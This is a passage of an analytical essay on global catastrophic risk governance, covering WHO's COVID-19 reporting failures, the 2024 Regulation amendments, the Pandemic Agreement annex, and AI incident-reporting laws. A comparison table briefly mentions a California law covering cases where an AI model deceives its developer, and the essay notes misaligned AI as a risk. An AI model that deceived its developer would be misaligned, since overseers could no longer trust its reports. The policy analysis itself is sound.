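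The fault lay partly in the law and partly in how it was used, and the balance varied by task. Many states did not meet their clear duties to report and prepare. WHO had the power to seek independent information but was reluctant to use it. The rules themselves were defective in allowing only an all-or-nothing alarm, and hardly any law covered vaccine sharing.

Even so, poor compliance is partly a result of bad law. A rule that requires a government to damage its own economy, with no compensation for obeying and no penalty for refusing, will probably fail again under different officials. Governments knew this when they wrote the 2005 International Health Regulations, but they preferred weak rules that every country would accept to strong ones that might later bind them.

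### Repairs since 2020

States have since revised the Regulations and negotiated a new treaty. They adopted the revision on 1 June 2024, and it came into force on 19 September 2025, according to WHO's *Headlines* page. The previous major revision came two years after the SARS outbreak, although work on it had started long before. This one was adopted more than four years after the outbreak of COVID-19, a far worse disease.

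The amendments add a "pandemic emergency", a level of alarm above the existing one, for a disease that is spreading widely, or is likely to, and threatens to overwhelm health systems. This formalizes in law what WHO improvised on 11 March 2020. The amendments do not add the lower level that might have helped on 23 January, so a government with a small, puzzling cluster of cases still has the same reasons to stay silent.

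The revision also creates a committee of states to support compliance, without power to punish, and a mechanism to help poorer countries find money for their health systems. It makes fair access to health products an aim of the rules. The South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, says that the changes give WHO no new powers and that the real challenge is implementation. The committee could at least make failures more visible, but it is unlikely to criticise a powerful state because its own members are governments.

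Countries had until July 2025 to opt out of the amendments. Britain accepted all of them, according to a government answer to the UK Parliament. The United States rejected them on 18 July, as reported in ASCP's *US Rejects Amendments To WHO Health Rules Aimed At Improving Preparedness* (2025), which summarises a Reuters report.

The WHO Pandemic Agreement deals more directly with the problems of COVAX. The World Health Assembly adopted it on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding, but it is not yet in force. The treaty cannot take effect until states agree on an annex about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them (Chronicle.lu, *WHO delays pandemic treaty amid pathogen sharing dispute*, 2026). Countries can sign it only after that, and 60 must ratify it.

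The annex is meant to have countries quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, participating manufacturers would reserve a share of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO to distribute. The treaty sets a target of 20 percent of production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation. This would secure poorer countries' access to these products before an outbreak began, which COVAX could not do. It would also give governments a reason to share what they find, though mainly after they have admitted to an outbreak.

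States missed their first deadline for the annex in May 2026 and gave themselves another year. Developing countries want binding contracts that users must sign before receiving a pathogen or its sequence (Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan, *WHA79*, 2026). Pakistan accused some states of trying to "hollow out" the promise to treat pathogen sharing and benefit sharing equally (Health Policy Watch, *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*). In September, negotiators were still discussing which pathogens to cover, including whether to leave out influenza viruses (Ramakrishnan, *WHO*, 2026).

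After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). Governments now aim to finish in time for the Assembly of May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Even with a completed annex, a manufacturer's promise to reserve doses would be of little use if the government of the country where its factory stands blocked exports, and WHO would have no power to overrule that government.

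The United States' withdrawal from WHO, which took effect in January 2026, has worsened the organisation's financial weakness. WHO cut its core budget for 2026 and 2027 by 21 percent, from $5.3 billion to $4.2 billion, and reduced its headquarters departments from 76 to 34, according to 林's *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026) in the Taiwanese outlet Newtalk. It had 9,401 staff at the beginning of 2025 and lost 2,371 within about half a year. Part of the reduction came from cuts by other donors.

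These losses matter as much as the new rules for the question Liu and colleagues raise about resilience. WHO kept working through COVID-19, and most governments still want it to exist. But a dispute between two countries paralysed the Security Council in 2020, one country's export restrictions delayed COVAX in 2021, and the loss of one member has now forced WHO to cut staff it would need in the next emergency. The new rules do little to reduce the system's dependence on a few powerful states.

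China now pays the largest share of WHO's compulsory membership fees, but its voluntary donations remained low in 2025, according to The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026). In May 2025, China promised a further $500 million over five years. Seventeen months later, Newtalk could find no record of specific payments under that pledge.

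## Whether the lessons carry over to other risks, and how the article was received

The third lesson, on possible futures for the study and governance of existential risk, is the hardest to test because Liu and colleagues do not name them in their abstract. Readers can still examine how scholarship and governance have changed since.

Liu, Lauta and Maas had little earlier research on governance to build on. In *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (2020), Kemp and Rhodes called the subject "understudied" and knew of only a handful of studies on whether international law or the United Nations was fit to deal with such risks. Sundaram and Mani drew on that survey in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2025) to describe much the same situation. States mostly deal with catastrophic risks one hazard at a time, often without clear means of enforcement, and pay less attention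 to the vulnerabilities that can turn a hazard into a catastrophe.

Scholarship has grown faster. Sundaram and Mani found 455 documents on "existential risk" up to 2024 in Scopus, a database of academic publications. Authors in the United States and Britain accounted for 64.8 percent of the recent literature, and authors in Africa for 1.1 percent. The steep growth began around 2010, before the pandemic, but Sundaram and Mani think COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine made governments pay more attention.

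### The argument for transfer

Any forecast of this kind needs a reason to think that a pandemic is informative about other catastrophes. The usual argument runs as follows:

1. Before 2020, the world was better prepared for a pandemic than for most other global catastrophes.
2. The response to COVID-19 still fell badly short.
3. It fell short mainly for reasons that would also apply to other catastrophes.
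4. Governments would therefore probably handle a catastrophe they had prepared for less even worse.

Only the second step is in the abstract of "Apocalypse Now?", and the first comes from Rietveld and colleagues at CSER. The third step often goes unstated, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Others have drawn conclusions like the fourth. For example, Just Security's *A Pandemic Isn't the Only Kind of Catastrophic Risk* treated COVID-19 as a reason for the United States to prepare for bioterrorism, nuclear war and climate change.

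Rietveld and colleagues base their claim about preparedness on the organisations that already watch for outbreaks, and on established research and investment. They think significantly more money, knowledge and infrastructure are available for a pandemic than for asteroid deflection or environmental protection. But they qualify this with "at least in principle", and their comparison seems to include whole health systems, which countries built mainly to treat ordinary illness.

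Some of the specific preparation was thin. The Netherlands rehearsed an influenza epidemic in 2019, but the exercise dealt largely with communication and coordination and left little room for the dilemmas of a real outbreak. Participants later said it bore no comparison to COVID-19. A failure after good preparation is much more worrying than one after poor preparation, so the less ready countries were in 2019, the less their failure implies about other risks for which they are also unready.

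New Zealand's experience also complicates the argument. According to Boyd and Wilson (2021), in *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks*, the country's pandemic plan concentrated on influenza, and its decision makers had not considered closing the border or running managed quarantine. Those turned out to be its most effective measures. A government can evidently improvise a good response, at least in a remote island country with some weeks of warning.

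Studying only pandemics also creates a selection problem, because an outbreak becomes a pandemic only if it gets past the defences. COVID-19 alone therefore cannot show how often the institutions fail. A fair estimate would have to count successes such as SARS, which health authorities stopped in 2003 after fewer than 1,000 deaths. Such successes would be little comfort for existential risks, where a single failure is enough.

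### Which lessons travel

Rietveld and colleagues expect the lessons that transfer to other risks to be mainly about governance, communication and preparedness. Lessons about masks or the spread of a virus have little relevance to climate change or the rapid development of AI. Timescales also differ, since the pandemic developed within weeks and climate change takes decades.

Rietveld and colleagues propose to find those lessons by looking for "inflection points", decisions that significantly changed the course of the pandemic. For each one, researchers would ask what decision-makers knew at the time, how they decided, whether they could have carried out the alternatives and how they explained themselves to the public. The researchers would then estimate what a different decision might have achieved, which depends on guesses about events that never happened. Rietveld and colleagues' early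 judgement is that January and February 2020 were "lost months", but their paper is a research agenda and has more questions than results.

Asteroids are a useful test because Rietveld and colleagues mention them as a risk that receives fewer resources. After a United Nations committee made recommendations in 2013, scientists and space agencies set up one network to share observations of dangerous asteroids and another to plan how to deflect them. In late 2024, as Sundaram and Mani recount, astronomers put the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth at more than 1 percent. This triggered the first network, which informed governments and organised more observations. By April 2025, the network had ruled out the danger.

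So a small, cheap institution gave its warning promptly, while a much larger one had struggled to do so in January 2020. The most likely explanation is incentives. No country loses trade by reporting an asteroid, and astronomers elsewhere can check the orbit. The asteroid network did face an easy test, since 2024 YR4 could have destroyed a city at most and nobody had to pay for a deflection mission. But the comparison suggests a narrower argument for applying the lessons of COVID-19 to other risks, which is that the failures of 2020 are most likely to recur where telling the truth or helping others goes against a government's own interests. That is true of many catastrophic risks, though not all.

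COVID-19 was also mild by the field's standards. Its death toll was far below even the 10 percent of the world's population that Sundaram and Mani use as their threshold for a global catastrophe. Rietveld and colleagues reply with the usual argument for learning from smaller disasters, and add that COVID-19 resembles the catastrophes likely in the coming decades more closely than the 1918 influenza or the Chernobyl accident does.

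Some evidence from the pandemic suggests that people might follow public health rules more closely in a worse one. Rietveld and colleagues cite research in which people who feared the virus more were more likely to comply, and note that compliance fell as the virus became familiar. A deadlier disease might keep people afraid, and so careful, for longer. But it might also keep nurses and lorry drivers home from work, which COVID-19 mostly did not.

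### What policymakers said

People who work on other risks can also provide evidence on whether the causes of failure are general. For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people whose work covered the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants in the British government, the United States Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others worked for companies or civil society groups. The interviews ran from late 2019 through 2020 and lasted 30 to 80 minutes each. Nathan and Hyams asked open questions about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance was coping and what hindered it. They then looked for themes in the transcripts rather than testing a hypothesis.

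Many interviewees were sceptical of existing arrangements, whichever technology they worked on, and several expected governments to act only after a disaster. One senior adviser predicted in late 2019 that the need for pandemic preparedness would become obvious only when it was too late, as with American homeland security before September 2001. Someone who wrote AI policy was unsure what the response to an international AI crisis would be. Interviewees' explanations included competition between states and a political system that rewards short-term thinking, and one compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs.

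Nathan and Hyams take this as a reason to treat the governance of catastrophic risks as a more unified problem, which would support the assumption that the causes of failure are general. The evidence is suggestive at best. They found their interviewees through trusted contacts and further introductions, and they do not claim that 16 people can represent all policymakers. People who work on a neglected problem may also tend to think that governments neglect it. Some of the interviews took place after the pandemic had begun, so they are not independent of it. One British official agreed that the answer they had just given would have been different a year earlier.

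The study is more useful for separating obstacles that are easy to remove from harder ones. Some risks drop off the agenda because busy officials have no established way of talking about them. One interviewee helped a congressional aide change a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of a catastrophic risk. Another thought the term "global catastrophic risk" scared senior leaders. Changing a few words will help much less where states are competing for military or economic advantage. Vaccine hoarding and China's early reporting look more like problems of competition, for which Nathan and Hyams have the fewest remedies.

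### A contrary lesson

Several of the interviewees distrusted grand designs. One said that turf battles between bureaucracies would defeat any "lovely system" somebody invented. Stephen Davies builds his argument on a similar distrust in *Apocalypse Next* (2024), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a British free-market think tank. According to the IEA's summary, he treats COVID-19 as a "warning shot" and accepts that catastrophic risks are becoming more numerous and more probable, but he considers top-down planning and global megaprojects "largely ineffective and inflexible" and recommends decentralised decisions, entrepreneurship and innovation. Bostrom argued nearly the opposite in 2019, that unknown dangers from new technology are a strong reason for world government and unprecedented surveillance.

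The pandemic offers Davies some support. Many government plans were for the wrong disease, and New Zealand did well by going against the WHO's travel advice. Private companies also developed several of the vaccines.

However, governments paid for much of that development and ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines would work. Vaccine buying was also highly decentralised, which is much of the reason COVAX fell short. Boyd and Wilson give the standard economic explanation that markets tend to undersupply global public goods without coordination. A country that pays for good disease surveillance protects other countries too, so it has reason to spend less than would be best for the world.

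"Decentralised" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that countries decide for themselves or that individuals and firms do. New Zealand acted independently of WHO, but its national government ordered the border closure and quarantine. Its success is evidence for letting countries make their own decisions, but hardly any evidence for leaving decisions to individuals and firms. Asteroids are also a problem for Davies's argument. NASA, a government agency, changed the course of one in a 2022 test, and it is hard to see who would have bought that service on a market.

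### Artificial intelligence

The abstract of "Apocalypse Now?" does not mention AI. In their 2018 paper, Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want) among the risks that researchers often trace to a single event that leads directly to extinction. They worry that researchers who focus on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, overlook indirect routes to disaster. AI could make a society fragile while remaining under human control. For instance, hospitals, banks and power grids might all come to depend on the same few AI systems and lose the staff who could work without them.

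COVID-19 provides little evidence about how likely other catastrophes are, but it is more relevant to whether anyone would raise the alarm in time. Governments have long had a duty to notify WHO of dangerous outbreaks, and some AI developers now have comparable duties.

| | Outbreaks | AI in the European Union | AI in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | International Health Regulations | AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act |
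| Who reports | The national government | The developer | The developer |
| Who receives the report | WHO | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Deadline | 24 hours | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger |
| What triggers the duty | An event that might become an international emergency | An incident that has led to serious harm | Mostly actual harm, but also some cases in which a model deceives its developer |
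| Penalty for silence | None | A fine | A fine of up to $1 million for large developers |

New York has passed a similar law, with a 72-hour deadline, that takes effect in January 2027. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has published a common format for AI incident reports, but using it is voluntary. No worldwide treaty requires a government to tell other governments about a serious AI incident.

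The AI laws have a clear advantage over the outbreak rules because a regulator can fine a company, while WHO cannot fine a state. But they mostly apply only after harm has occurred, and no body has WHO's job of warning every country. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) found similar gaps when it compared the published arrangements of 24 countries. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and cross-border information sharing was also weak. The World Internet Conference is based in China, and its assessment leaves out military AI.

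The experience of January 2020 seems to apply fairly well here because the incentives are similar. A company that reports an incident may lose customers, and a government that regards AI as a strategic asset may prefer to keep an incident at a domestic company quiet. Outsiders could find such an incident even harder to detect than an outbreak, since doctors and journalists can notice patients, but an incident inside a company's computers may leave nothing for outsiders to see.

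### Who cites the article, and who cites the model

Published discussion of "Apocalypse Now?" is scarce. Boyd and Wilson cite it twice on cognitive biases in their proposal for a New Zealand parliamentary commissioner for extreme risks. They first cite it, alongside a New Zealand report, for the claim that such biases explain why people ignore risks like the pandemic. They later cite it for two biases that may lead analysts to overlook risks: a preference for near-term, direct causes, and "exponential blindness", the tendency to underestimate how quickly something grows when it keeps doubling. For example, an outbreak of 100 cases that doubles every three days reaches 102,400 cases in 30 days.

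Boyd and Wilson accept these points without argument and do not discuss the article's three lessons. There seems to be no published criticism of the article. Boyd and Wilson's citations suggest that Liu and colleagues thought human psychology was part of why institutions fell short. If so, that would support the argument that the lessons carry over to other risks, since people who misjudge the growth of an epidemic may also misjudge other fast-growing dangers. But it would not explain why governments exposed to the same biases performed so differently.

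The 2018 paper has had far more influence than the 2020 article. Rietveld and colleagues cite the earlier work but not the later one, although the later one covers almost the same subject as theirs. Nathan and Hyams also cite only the 2018 paper, for the point that apparently separate risks may combine into a catastrophe.

Part of the explanation may be where the two works appeared. The 2018 paper came out in *Futures*, and Sundaram and Mani say that futures studies journals are the closest thing existential risk research has to journals of its own. The 2020 article came out in a journal of humanitarian law, where fewer existential risk researchers would look. It also appeared when many people were publishing lessons from COVID-19.

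Sundaram and Mani call the 2018 paper's framing "influential" and give two examples. One is a study of climate change as a possible global catastrophe. The other, which Mani led, uses the idea of existential vulnerabilities to find places where a moderate volcanic eruption could do global damage, such as by cutting shipping lanes and undersea cables. This is a real application of the model because it identifies a danger that ranking eruptions by size would miss. However, Sundaram and Mani leave exposure out of their summary of the model, so the general idea seems to have spread more widely than the exact formula.

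The editors of the anthology that reprinted the paper in 2024 go further and describe its approach as "now widely adopted", pointing to other chapters that use it. Both judgements come from people with some connection to the paper. Sundaram and Mani work at CSER, where Liu, Lauta and Maas first presented it at a conference in 2016, and they thank Maas for his support with their review. But the trend they describe extends beyond this paper. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp also urge researchers on existential risk to learn from advances in risk assessment elsewhere, which is roughly what Liu and colleagues had done with disaster studies.

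It is harder to say how much the paper influenced the 2023 briefing note on hazards with escalation potential, which the UN disaster office published with the International Science Council. A connection is plausible because the two organisations commissioned Sundaram and Mani's review to inform the note, and the review credits the 2018 paper. But the note's similar scheme could equally have come directly from disaster studies.
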